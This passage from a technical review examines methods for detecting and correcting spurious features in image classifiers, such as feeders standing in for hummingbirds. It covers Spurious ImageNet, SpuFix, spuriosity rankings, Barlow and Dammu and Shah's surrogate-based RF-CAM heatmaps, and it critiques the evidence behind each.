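the chance that a random hummingbird picture gets a higher hummingbird probability than a random photograph from the set without a hummingbird. A classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1. At 0.5 it does not separate the two groups at all. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for some of the networks tested in 2022 and 2023. The last column shows the average after SpuFix, a correction explained below. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories, and LAION-2B is a collection of captioned web images.

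| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
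| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Larger training sets helped, possibly because ImageNet-21k includes categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A network that learns these categories has another label for what would otherwise be evidence of a hummingbird, a flagpole or a koala. The same ViT-B scored 0.931 and the same ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 before the final training on ImageNet, and both scores fell after training on its shorter list of labels. The Swin transformers' scores rose, with Swin-B going from 0.808 to 0.877.

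The robust networks did worst, which agrees with the noise tests of Singla and colleagues. However, Neuhaus and colleagues found no clear difference between transformers and convolutional networks, whereas Singla and colleagues did.

A classifier can have an AUC near 1 and still mislabel many photographs, because AUC depends only on how the probabilities are ranked. For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, a ConvNeXt-L with extra pretraining had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the quill-free photographs "quill", with less confidence than it had for real quills. For "puck", it had an AUC of 0.69 and labelled every puck-free photograph "puck". The puck is tiny or out of view in many training pictures, and the network seems to have learned the players and the rink instead.

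The selection of photographs also exaggerates the problem, because the set includes only photographs that at least two classifiers got wrong. The error rate on the set is therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier would mislabel an ordinary photograph of a feeder. The four classifiers used to select the photographs seem to be at only a small disadvantage. ConvNeXt-B, which was one of them, scored 0.802, and the larger ConvNeXt-L, which was not, scored 0.803.

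MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, show how much the result depends on the classifier. They ran the photographs for six classes through four classifiers. A robust ResNet-50 assigned 93% of the photographs for "hummingbird" to that class, compared with 60% and 37% for two standard versions of ResNet-50 and 33% for a vision transformer. For "flagpole", all four were wrong on at least 94% of the photographs. A single photograph that one network misclassifies is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both were trained on ImageNet.

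### Which part of the photograph is responsible

If a classifier labels a photograph of a feeder "hummingbird" when no bird is present, something other than a hummingbird was sufficient for the label. That may not have been the feeder, since the photograph also contains a garden, a certain light and particular colours. This doubt is serious for hummingbirds because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, and many of the photographs the component retrieved show red flowers. Neuhaus and colleagues added feeder pictures from Flickr to their illustrations and describe the feature in the test set as "bird feeder/red flowers".

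When MaungMaung and colleagues changed the colour of a red flower that a classifier had labelled "hummingbird", the label changed, although the flower's shape stayed the same. The classifier also labelled a red feeder "hummingbird". But it did not give that label to a backpack after they transferred the red flower's style to it, so colour and texture alone were not enough. They tested only a handful of images, but the results suggest that the feature a person would call "feeder" may be closer to "red, flower-like shape".

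The test set has no matched control, such as the same garden without the feeder. The AUC also compares two groups of photographs from different collections. If classifiers are generally less confident on OpenImages photographs, the AUC would rise for reasons unrelated to feeders, and the test would understate reliance on them.

Removing the object from its own picture keeps the rest of the scene the same. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes a test in which software fills the object's place with plausible background and a pretrained ConvNeXt-Base classifies the result. If accuracy on a class stays high without its objects, the network can predict that class from context. Editing is again a problem, however, because the filled region may contain traces of the object. The test also covers the whole background at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the feeder from that of the garden either.

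### Removing a component with SpuFix

Since the logit is a sum of components, one can take a spurious component out of it. Neuhaus and colleagues call this correction SpuFix. If $\mathcal S_c$ is the set of components marked spurious for class $c$, the new score is

$$y^c_{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = y^c(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal S_c} \max\{\alpha^c_l(x),\, 0\}.$$

In the two-neuron example, the score for the empty feeder falls from 2.0 to 0.3, and the score for the hummingbird on a feeder falls from 3.4 to 1.7. The score for the hummingbird without a feeder stays at 1.4 because its feeder component is negative. SpuFix does not change the network's weights, so the network still encodes feeders and can still use them to predict other classes.

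Another network has different neurons, so it needs a matching direction. Let $\tilde\psi^c(x)$ be its weighted feature vector. For each spurious component, SpuFix takes the direction

$$b_l \;\propto\; \sum_{x \in T_c}\big(\tilde\psi^c(x)-\bar{\tilde\psi}^c\big)\,\alpha^c_l(x),$$

scaled to length 1. Of all directions, this is the one whose values vary most closely with the original component over the training pictures of the class. These directions need not be at right angles, so a least-squares fit works out how much of each one a picture contains. If that amount is $P_l(x)$, SpuFix subtracts $\max\{\langle\mathbf 1, b_l\rangle P_l(x), 0\}$ from the score. The procedure requires the training pictures but no retraining and no new labels. Its weakness is that the direction will also pick up anything that goes along with feeders in the training pictures, such as the way a hummingbird hovers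 in front of one.

The effect was large on the network in which the components were found. Its AUC for "bookshop", where the spurious feature is a shopfront, rose from 0.332 to 0.932, and 95 of the 100 classes improved. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 points, partly because some test pictures, once cropped, do not show the object. The gain was much smaller on ordinary networks, at most 0.047 in mean AUC, and their accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points.

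This result is somewhat circular, because the same values $\alpha^c_l$ are used to select the test photographs and to define the correction. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore gathered ten photographs each of feeders, buildings along canals and American flags, without using any network to filter them. The robust network gave 21 of the 30 the corresponding wrong label ("hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole"), and SpuFix reduced this to 7. The sample is small, but it is the best evidence that neither the errors nor the repair depends on how they built the test set. They report this test only for the robust network, where SpuFix works best.

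A more recent method removes the spurious feature inside the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. People can interpret many of these units. For each of seven classes from Spurious ImageNet, people examined the units that mattered most for one picture, picked out the spurious one and switched it off. For "freight car", this unit responded to graffiti. The mean AUC of a vision transformer rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for SpuFix, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. One picture per class was evidently enough to find a unit that also mattered for the other pictures, though seven classes with well-known shortcuts are an easy case.

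### Sorting the pictures of a class

Spurious ImageNet tests whether a feeder without a bird triggers "hummingbird". A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a hummingbird because there is no feeder. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, test for this without collecting any new photographs. They take the neurons labelled spurious in the Salient ImageNet studies and compute for each picture

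$$\text{spuriosity}_c(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N_c|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal N_c}\frac{F_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $\mathcal N_c$ is the set of spurious neurons for the class, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $i$ over the pictures of that class. Sorting by this number puts otters in rippling water at one end and otters on land at the other. The spurious gap is a classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test pictures of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

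Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy gap for 89 models over 357 classes. Every model was less accurate on the low-ranked pictures, mostly by 10 to 30 points. The gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, and they varied about three times as much across classes as across models. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a model learns from matters far more than how it is trained.

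That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Nearly all the models were trained on the same pictures, so the comparison hardly varies the training data. It also tests every model on the same ten pictures at each end of a class. If the otters on land are smaller or half hidden, all the models will do worse on them and show similar gaps, even if none of them uses water. Other results show that training matters too. In the Spurious ImageNet table, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 were trained on the same pictures but differ by 0.10 in mean AUC. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* reports that the training routine can substantially change a transformer's reliance on cues outside the object, even when the architecture stays the same.

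The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, meaning models did better when the spurious feature was weak. The most striking case is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the pictures with the strongest spurious feature, the body of a car. A model may label a picture of a whole car as some kind of car, and a person might well agree. For the five classes with the most negative gaps, a relabelled version of ImageNet lists several objects in 80% of the high-ranked pictures and in 8% of the low-ranked ones. A negative gap can therefore indicate poor labels as well as a shortcut.

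Wang and colleagues also used the ranking to repair five networks. They retrained only the final layer of each on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures per class, stopping once the average gap fell below 5 points. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gap. Unlike SpuFix, retraining on the lowest-ranked pictures changes the networks' weights, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary test pictures more than SpuFix does.

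### The same tests on vision-language models

Newer work applies both tests to vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often a model recognises an object when the spurious feature is also present, and how much more often it reports an absent object when the feature is present. For example, Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant when there was none seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

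A language model proposes the features, and an object detector ranks the pictures by how confidently it finds each feature. The method therefore doesn't need neurons that people have labelled, a requirement that had left nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes without a ranking. Hosseini and colleagues found substantial gaps in all five models they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026, on data that included the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. They report the feature with the largest gap for each object, so the reported gaps are bigger than those of a typical feature, but a comparison with random rankings indicates that they are not just chance. The method can't find shortcuts that the language model doesn't propose or that the detector can't locate, such as sunlight.

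*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for photographs without the object at a much larger scale. For 380 kinds of object, it searches a collection of web images for photographs in which a model reports the object but a detector does not find it, then retrieves similar photographs to check that the error is systematic. Across three models, it found more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 groups. Some of the errors are easy to explain, such as mistaking water cannons for fireboats, but others are not, such as the beads in which PaliGemma, one of the models, reported a leopard. *DASH* uses a detector where Spurious ImageNet had two people check each photograph, so it is less certain that the object is really absent.

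## Comparing a classifier's heatmap with that of a surrogate trained on its errors

In the audits described so far, people judge whether the patterns that raise a class score belong to the object. Another approach starts from the classifier's mistakes. If a classifier misses hummingbirds mostly when no feeder is in the picture, the errors suggest that it relies on the feeder. Finding these errors requires only the class labels that the dataset already has. Dammu and Shah train a second, simpler model to predict when the classifier errs, turn what it has learned into a heatmap, and compare that heatmap with the classifier's own Grad-CAM heatmap.

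### Barlow: describing errors with robust neurons

Barlow, introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), applied the idea three years earlier. It is designed to describe any classifier's errors in terms that people can understand. Barlow passes the same pictures through a separate, adversarially robust ResNet-50 and records its 2,048 neuron activations for each one. Unless the classifier under study is that robust network, the activations describe the picture, much as tags would, and not how the classifier works inside.

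Barlow analyses one class at a time, grouping pictures by label or by prediction. Label grouping takes all pictures labelled "hummingbird", so the errors are hummingbirds that the classifier missed. Prediction grouping takes all pictures that the classifier called "hummingbird", so the errors are false alarms. Within a group, Barlow keeps the 20 neurons whose activations give the most information about whether the classifier was wrong. It then fits a decision tree that sorts each picture using at most three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron's activation is below 0.36.

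Each path ends in a cluster of pictures, called a leaf. The leaf's error rate, ER, is the share of its pictures that the classifier got wrong, and its error coverage, EC, is the share of the whole group's errors that it contains. Singla and colleagues score a tree $T$ by its average leaf error rate:

$$\mathrm{ALER}(T) = \sum_{l} \mathrm{ER}(C_l)\,\mathrm{EC}(C_l),$$

where $C_l$ is the set of pictures in leaf $l$. At least one leaf must have an error rate as high as this average. A score well above the error rate of the whole group therefore means that the tree has found a cluster where errors are concentrated.

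The table shows some of the results for a standard ResNet-50, using trees with a single split. Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training images because the test set has only 50 per class. They report the error rate on the worse side of each split, and the rate on the other side can be calculated from their error coverage figures.

| Group | What the neuron responds to | Error rate, whole group | Error rate, weak activation | Error rate, strong activation |
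|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "purse" | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Labelled "monastery" | Greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Labelled "baseball" | Stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 0.5% |
| Labelled "maillot" (a swimsuit) | Water | 65.9% | 58.9% | 75.6% |
| Predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback" | Dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 16.3% |

The classifier missed monasteries twice as often when there was little greenery. Greenery is not part of a monastery, so this is what one would expect if the classifier used it as a shortcut. But monasteries with little greenery may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as standing in a crowded street.

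The collar result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it first appears. Singla and colleagues conclude from it that the collar is important for correct predictions. But a classifier that relied too heavily on collars would tend to mislabel other dogs with collars as ridgebacks, which would raise the error rate for pictures with a collar, and the error rate for those pictures was lower. Collars may simply be common on the ridgebacks in ImageNet and rare on the animals that the classifier confuses with them.

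Barlow also relies on a person to decide whether a feature is spurious. Singla and colleagues distinguish spurious features from overemphasised ones, which belong to the object but influence the classifier too much. They first give the purse's buckle as an example of overemphasis but later describe it as correlated with the class and not causal, so even Barlow's designers did not classify the buckle consistently.

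In a study of whether engineers could use the results, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft examined Barlow's trees for a robust ResNet-50. Each looked at two groups of pictures. All could describe the neurons behind the errors in at least one group, and ten could do so in both. One noticed that a neuron used for "seat belt" seemed to respond to hair. They most often proposed collecting more varied data, but the study did not test whether this would reduce the errors.

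### Dammu and Shah's method

Barlow describes clusters of errors, but a classifier can also rely on a shortcut when its answer is correct, for example by recognising a hummingbird only by the feeder. Dammu and Shah want to flag such pictures individually. They assume that a model trained on the classifier's errors can learn which features go with correct answers. If the classifier's answer is correct but its heatmap highlights something other than those features, the classifier may have reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

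Dammu and Shah train one surrogate per class to predict whether the classifier gets a picture wrong. Each surrogate's input is a vector made from the classifier's final activation maps, not the picture itself. They take the gradient of the class score with respect to each map, as in Grad-CAM, and normalise the gradients. The input vector is these normalised gradients plus the maps' mean activations, the $F_k$ of the earlier formulas. The surrogates use XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

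Next they calculate SHAP values, which divide a model's output for one picture among its inputs. One reveals the inputs to the model in some order and records how much the output changes when a particular input appears. The SHAP value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Here is an invented example with two maps, one that responds to the bird and one that responds to the feeder:

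| Inputs revealed | Surrogate's score for "classified correctly" |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Bird | 2.0 |
| Feeder | 1.0 |
| Bird and feeder | 1.8 |

The bird adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.9. The feeder adds nothing if it comes first and lowers the score by 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to −0.1. In this picture, the surrogate associates the bird with a correct answer and the feeder weakly with an error.

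RF-CAM is the heatmap that Dammu and Shah build from these values. Like Grad-CAM, it is a weighted sum of the activation maps $A^k$, but its weights are the SHAP values $\phi_k$ in place of the averaged gradients $\alpha^c_k$:

$$L^{\text{RF}} = \sum_k \phi_k A^k.$$

Dammu and Shah use "RF" to mean robust features, which are those the surrogate associates with correct classification. This requires a positive SHAP value to count towards "correct", but they describe the surrogate as predicting misclassification and do not say which outcome a positive value counts towards. If it counts towards "error", the heatmap shows the opposite of what they intend unless they reversed the sign.

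They then apply a threshold of 0.78 to the heatmaps and compute the mean squared difference between them. If $\hat G$ and $\hat R$ are the thresholded Grad-CAM and RF-CAM heatmaps and $N$ is the number of pixels, the difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(\hat G_{ij}-\hat R_{ij}\big)^2.$$

A large difference between the two heatmaps on a correctly classified picture flags a possible shortcut. A person then looks at the picture and decides whether the flag is right. After a person confirms a spurious correlation, the method retrieves similar pictures so people do not have to search for each case.

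### The comparison on two small maps

Suppose the activation maps in the example have only four pixels, with the bird at the top left and the feeder at the bottom right:

$$A^{\text{bird}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\text{feeder}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the Grad-CAM weights be 0.2 for the bird and 0.8 for the feeder, meaning that the feeder contributes most of the hummingbird score. With the SHAP values from above, the two heatmaps are

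$$L^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{RF}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0\\ 0 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The method sets negative values to zero, divides each heatmap by its highest value, and replaces every value above 0.78 with 1 and every other value with 0. This leaves only the feeder's pixel in the Grad-CAM heatmap and only the bird's pixel in the RF-CAM heatmap. The two heatmaps differ in two of four pixels, so $D = 0.5$.

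The threshold makes $D$ sensitive to small changes in the classifier. If the bird's Grad-CAM weight were 0.62, its pixel would be 0.775 after division and would still disappear. If the weight were 0.63, the pixel would be 0.788 and would remain, and $D$ would fall to 0.25.

A large difference can also occur without a spurious correlation. If the bird's tail takes the feeder's place in the example, so that the surrogate associates the beak with correct answers while the classifier relies more on the tail, $D$ is again 0.5, even though both regions belong to the bird. Conversely, if a bird sits so close to the feeder that both fall within one cell of the coarse heatmap, the heatmaps agree whether the classifier uses the bird or the feeder.

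### The pictures flagged in ImageNet

On ImageNet, Dammu and Shah's method flagged 18,062 of 50,000 test images (36.12%). Their examples include a racquet with a tennis court and a train with its tracks, both plausible shortcuts.

The researchers did not measure how many of the flags people would confirm. The 36.12% is the share of pictures where the two heatmaps disagreed by more than a chosen amount, and the share with a real shortcut could be much lower. The method is meant to flag only correctly classified pictures, so the flag rate among those pictures is higher than 36.12%. If the classifier was right on about 80% of the test pictures, the method flagged about 45% of the correctly classified ones.

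Dammu and Shah set a threshold of 15 for the difference but give no scale, so it is unclear how much disagreement the method requires. If the heatmaps run from 0 to 1, $D$ cannot exceed 1, and the method would never flag anything. They may have summed the squared differences instead of averaging them. On a 7 × 7 heatmap, which a ResNet-50 produces for pictures 224 pixels wide, a total of 15 would then equal complete disagreement in 15 of the 49 cells. If they did average the squared differences, but over pixels that ran from 0 to 255, complete disagreement in twelve of a heatmap's 50,176 pixels would be enough. Someone repeating the study would have to guess which calculation was used, and the share of flagged pictures would depend on that choice.

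Dammu and Shah claim that their method needs much less human work than earlier ones. It avoids outlines, but so do the audits of Singla and Feizi and of Neuhaus and colleagues. Checking all 18,062 flagged pictures at an assumed ten seconds each would take about 50 hours, compared with the 13 hours that one researcher needed to review components for all 1,000 classes. Retrieval would reduce the 50 hours by an amount that depends on how often the retrieved pictures share the confirmed shortcut.

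### What the surrogates' accuracy can show

The surrogates predicted the classifier's errors with 99.93% accuracy on ImageNet, and with 96.58% and 95.28% accuracy on two sets of generated images. Dammu and Shah take this as a sign that the surrogates learned robust features. RF-CAM depends on that conclusion, because there is no reason to trust the heatmap of a surrogate that predicts errors by some other means.

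Accuracy overstates how well a surrogate predicts errors, because errors are the minority. If a classifier is right on 80% of pictures, a surrogate that always predicts "correct" is also right 80% of the time. The ImageNet surrogates' 99.93% is far above that, so they must have learned something about the errors. The kind of information they could have learned depends on whether Dammu and Shah assigned each picture to the surrogate for its predicted class or for its true class, and their wording allows either.

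If they grouped the pictures by predicted class, the surrogate for "hummingbird" had to separate real hummingbirds from false alarms without the true label. Researchers have studied this problem extensively, mostly using the classifier's confidence. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers after discarding each one's low-confidence predictions. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy when 47% of the pictures were kept, and 95% when 80% were kept. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach even 95% at any confidence threshold. A surrogate with 99.93% accuracy would do far better. If the classifier were right on 80% of pictures, rejecting every predicted error would leave about 80% of the pictures, with an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

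Error prediction has not come close to the surrogate's 99.93% accuracy since. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measures error prediction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. For two versions of ViT-B/16, ordinary confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 and 0.865 on unaltered ImageNet images. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but if a classifier made errors on 20% of images, a surrogate that predicted those errors with 99.93% accuracy would have an AUROC above 0.99.

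Shin and Kim's method uses the feature vector, much as Dammu and Shah's surrogates use mean activations. It measures how far a picture's features lie from those of correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, after removing the main directions of variation. On their five main ImageNet networks, the method beat 19 others, apart from a near-tie with one on the ResNet-50. Yet on the three networks whose results they report in full, combining it with confidence raised the average AUROC on altered and unusual pictures by less than 0.01. The comparison is indirect because Shin and Kim's method does not train on errors as the surrogates do. Still, the gap is so wide that 99.93% is surprising for a surrogate without access to the true label.

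Errors that come from ambiguous labels make it even more surprising. Some ImageNet pictures show several objects, such as a car and its wheel, but have only one label. Whether a prediction of "sports car" counts as an error can then depend on which object the label happens to name. The surrogate cannot reliably infer this from the activations, however well it has learned what cars and wheels look like.

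If the pictures were grouped by true class, high accuracy is much easier to reach. The surrogate for "hummingbird" then sees only pictures labelled "hummingbird" and has to predict whether the classifier called them hummingbirds. The mean activations completely determine this, because the classifier computes all its logits from them. A surrogate could therefore do well by imitating the classifier. If feeders raise the hummingbird score, they make the classifier more likely to answer "hummingbird", which is always correct in this group. The surrogate would then learn the feeder as a robust feature because the classifier uses it as a shortcut.

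Barlow's results also suggest that errors are easier to predict when the group reveals the true label. Singla and colleagues counted how often a tree's main leaf had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the group's and contained at least 20% of the errors. With one question per tree and a standard ResNet-50, this was true for 59.6% of classes under label grouping and 21.1% under prediction grouping. Label grouping gave better trees even when the groups' overall error rates were similar.

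### How a gradient can reveal the error

Under true-class grouping, the gradients in the input may make the task easier still. Dammu and Shah do not discuss this problem. It is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. A ResNet-50's logit $y^c$ adds up the averages of its final maps, each taken over $Z$ positions and multiplied by a class weight $w^c_k$. Raising one value $A^k_{ij}$ by a small amount raises its map's average by $1/Z$ of that amount and the logit by $w^c_k/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore

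$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

Selvaraju and colleagues derive the same relation. Its right-hand side does not depend on the picture, so the gradients for a given class are the same for a clear picture of a hummingbird, a picture of an empty feeder and a blank image. Grad-CAM heatmaps still differ between pictures because the gradients weight different activation maps. But Dammu and Shah also give the gradients to the surrogate as input, where the only information they carry is the class they were computed for.

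Suppose the pictures are all labelled "hummingbird" and the gradients belong to the predicted class. Every correctly classified picture then has the gradients of "hummingbird", and every misclassified one has those of another class. Let the weights for the beak and feeder maps be 1.0 and 1.0 for "hummingbird", and 0.3 and 0.1 for "bee". Scaled to length 1, the gradients are as follows:

| Picture of a hummingbird | Prediction | Beak gradient | Feeder gradient |
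|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | Hummingbird | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| On a feeder | Hummingbird | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Behind leaves | Bee | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Blurred | Bee | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The rule "correct if the feeder gradient is above 0.5" is right every time, even though only one picture shows a feeder. A tree using this rule would give the feeder map a positive SHAP value for the correctly classified pictures. RF-CAM would then highlight the feeder in the second picture, agree with a Grad-CAM heatmap that also highlights it, and leave the shortcut unflagged. A rule based on the beak gradient would work equally well, so which map is credited may be down to chance. Adding mean activations to the gradients could blur the difference between the classes, but the surrogate has 2,048 maps in which to find it.

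Grouping pictures by predicted class removes this leak, because every picture in a group then has the same gradients and the surrogate can learn nothing from them. Using the true class for both the grouping and the gradients also removes it.

The derivation further assumes that the gradients are those of the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from the logit, before the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities $p_c$. Dammu and Shah do not state which they used. For a probability, the gradient is

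$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{p_c}{Z}\Big(w^c_k - \sum_j p_j w^j_k\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all classes $j$. This does vary between pictures. Its size depends on the classifier's confidence, and its direction depends on which other classes have high probabilities. Scaling the gradients to length 1 removes the size but keeps the direction. Under predicted-class grouping, the surrogate could therefore learn which rival classes tend to accompany errors, which is legitimate information but would hardly explain an accuracy of 99.93%. Under true-class grouping, the direction would still largely give away the prediction.

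A related leak affects explanation methods more widely. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, which compute importance for a chosen class, can reveal that class through the features they select. They give low scores to evidence against the class, so the remaining features can make it look more likely than the full input does. In one example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies" from the note "denies chest pain". The paper tests predictions from selected features and does not study gradients as inputs to a surrogate, but the cause is similar in that a quantity computed for a particular class carries information about that class.

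A direct check would be to leave out the gradients, group the pictures by predicted class, and measure accuracy on pictures not used to train the surrogates. If accuracy stayed near 99.93%, that would be a remarkable finding about the classifier's errors. Even then, a feature that predicts correct answers might not be part of the object.

### Shortcuts that cause no errors

A method that learns from errors can find a shortcut only if the shortcut affects the error rate in the pictures it examines. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of hummingbirds with a feeder in view and 95% of those without one. It may still rely on the feeder when there is one, for example to recognise birds partly hidden by leaves. But the presence of a feeder doesn't help predict the classifier's errors, so Barlow would not select the feeder neuron. Prediction grouping would help only if the dataset contained pictures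 of empty feeders, or of bees on feeders, that the classifier mistook for hummingbirds.

The stronger the correlation in the data, the fewer pictures there are in which the shortcut causes an error. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) illustrates this with a model trained on data that contained a shortcut. Visual patterns linked to the shortcut stopped predicting the class only when the test data broke the correlation. Restoring the correlation for a model trained without the shortcut made the same patterns predictive again. On data where the correlation holds, such a shortcut produces correct answers, so analyzing errors reveals little about it.

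Barlow would overlook such a shortcut, whereas Dammu and Shah's surrogate may treat it as a robust feature. They acknowledge that this happens when the data contain no counter-examples. If the classifier is right on every picture with a feeder and makes all its mistakes on pictures without one, an active feeder map is a reliable sign of a correct answer. In the four-pixel example, the SHAP values might then be 0.3 for the bird and 0.9 for the feeder. After thresholding, both heatmaps would show only the feeder, and $D$ would fall from 0.5 to zero even though the classifier had not changed.

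## Tests on images made by generators

Dammu and Shah designed their method partly for generated pictures, because they expect methods that need object outlines to fail on such pictures. Their main example is three pictures of gymnasts made by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2.1. A segmentation model labelled the gymnasts "kite" or "toothbrush" and did not recognise any of them as a person.

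Such an error would break a test like SPIRE, which could not hide the gymnast if no pixels were labelled "person". However, a mask wrongly labelled "kite" may still cover the gymnast exactly, and a test that only separates the object from its background could use it. Three pictures are also too few to establish a failure rate. Dammu and Shah suspect that segmentation fails more often even on generated pictures that look like photographs, but they did not measure this.

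### A third leg as a core attribute

Malformed objects are also hard to fit into existing definitions of core features. Singla and Feizi count a feature as core if it is always part of the object. A gymnast's third leg does not meet that definition, but it is not a separate object or part of the background either. Dammu and Shah therefore extend core attributes to anything that people would perceive as part of the object, even if they would not expect it to be there. Under this definition, if a generator draws a gymnast with three legs, all three are core.

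This definition has the advantage of describing what the generator depicts. If a heatmap falls on the extra leg, the classifier is using the gymnast, not the gym, so reporting reliance on context would be misleading.

The disadvantage is that a feature can be part of the depicted object without being part of what the label means. Suppose a generator often gives gymnasts a third leg but rarely does so with bakers. The extra leg then predicts "gymnast" in the generated training data but isn't part of the word's meaning, so the correlation is spurious. A classifier that relied on it would do worse on photographs of real gymnasts. Under the wider definition, however, the extra leg would count as core, so an audit using that definition would pass the classifier. An auditor needs to check separately whether the feature belongs to the depicted object and whether it would still accompany the label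 in photographs.

### Two generated datasets and their flags

Dammu and Shah made two datasets with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the first, they used COCO captions that name one of 75 kinds of object. They generated 100 training and 30 test images for each kind, or 9,750 in all. They left out "person" because people appear in the background of so many pictures. Most of the generated images look like photographs.

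Dammu and Shah meant the second dataset to contain more defects, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew people badly. It covers 40 occupations from ImageNet's categories of people. They used a model to caption the ImageNet photographs, replaced the pronouns in the captions with the occupation, and used the edited captions as prompts. This produced 52,000 pictures, 12,000 of them for testing.

The table shows how many test pictures the method flagged as possible shortcuts. The last column gives the share of correctly classified pictures, assuming the method flagged no others.

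| Test set | Classifier's accuracy | Flagged pictures | Share of all pictures | Share of correctly classified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.54% | 18,062 of 50,000 | 36.12% | 48% |
| Generated from COCO captions | 88.56% | 923 of 2,250 | 41.02% | 46% |
| Generated occupations | 83.19% | 4,103 of 12,000 | 34.19% | 41% |

Dammu and Shah take the similar rates as evidence that the method tolerates generated pictures. The method does run on them without flagging everything or nothing, but similar rates don't show that its flags are correct. A method that flagged 40% of pictures at random would also have similar rates on all three sets. People could check the flags by judging a sample of flagged and unflagged pictures from each set without knowing which had been flagged.

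They also show several pictures of gymnasts in which RF-CAM, the heatmap from the surrogate model, highlights malformed limbs. They conclude that the method can uncover associations that come from the generator. But a heatmap for "gymnast" might well highlight limbs of any shape. Without similar pictures of well-formed gymnasts, readers cannot tell whether RF-CAM highlights the limbs because they are malformed or just because they are limbs.

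### Studying a generator through a classifier

Dammu and Shah suggest that researchers could study a generator indirectly, by training a classifier on its images and looking for the classifier's shortcuts. Classifiers are easier to examine than generators, but a shortcut in the classifier may not come from the generator.

An association between kites and beaches in generated pictures may come from the prompts. If a caption mentions a beach, the generator is supposed to draw one, so the association may only reflect what the captions contained. The occupation dataset has the same problem, since its prompts describe ImageNet photographs.

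A shortcut may also come from earlier training. Dammu and Shah used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer on the generated images. This could reweight the network's existing features, but it could not teach the network new features for the generator's peculiarities. The approach can also miss associations, because a classifier does not use every correlation in its training data.

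A better design would train two classifiers from scratch, one on photographs and one on pictures generated from captions of the same photographs. Testing both on photographs in which the suspected feature and the object occur independently would show how much training on generated pictures increased or reduced reliance on the feature. Poorer image quality could still explain part of the difference.

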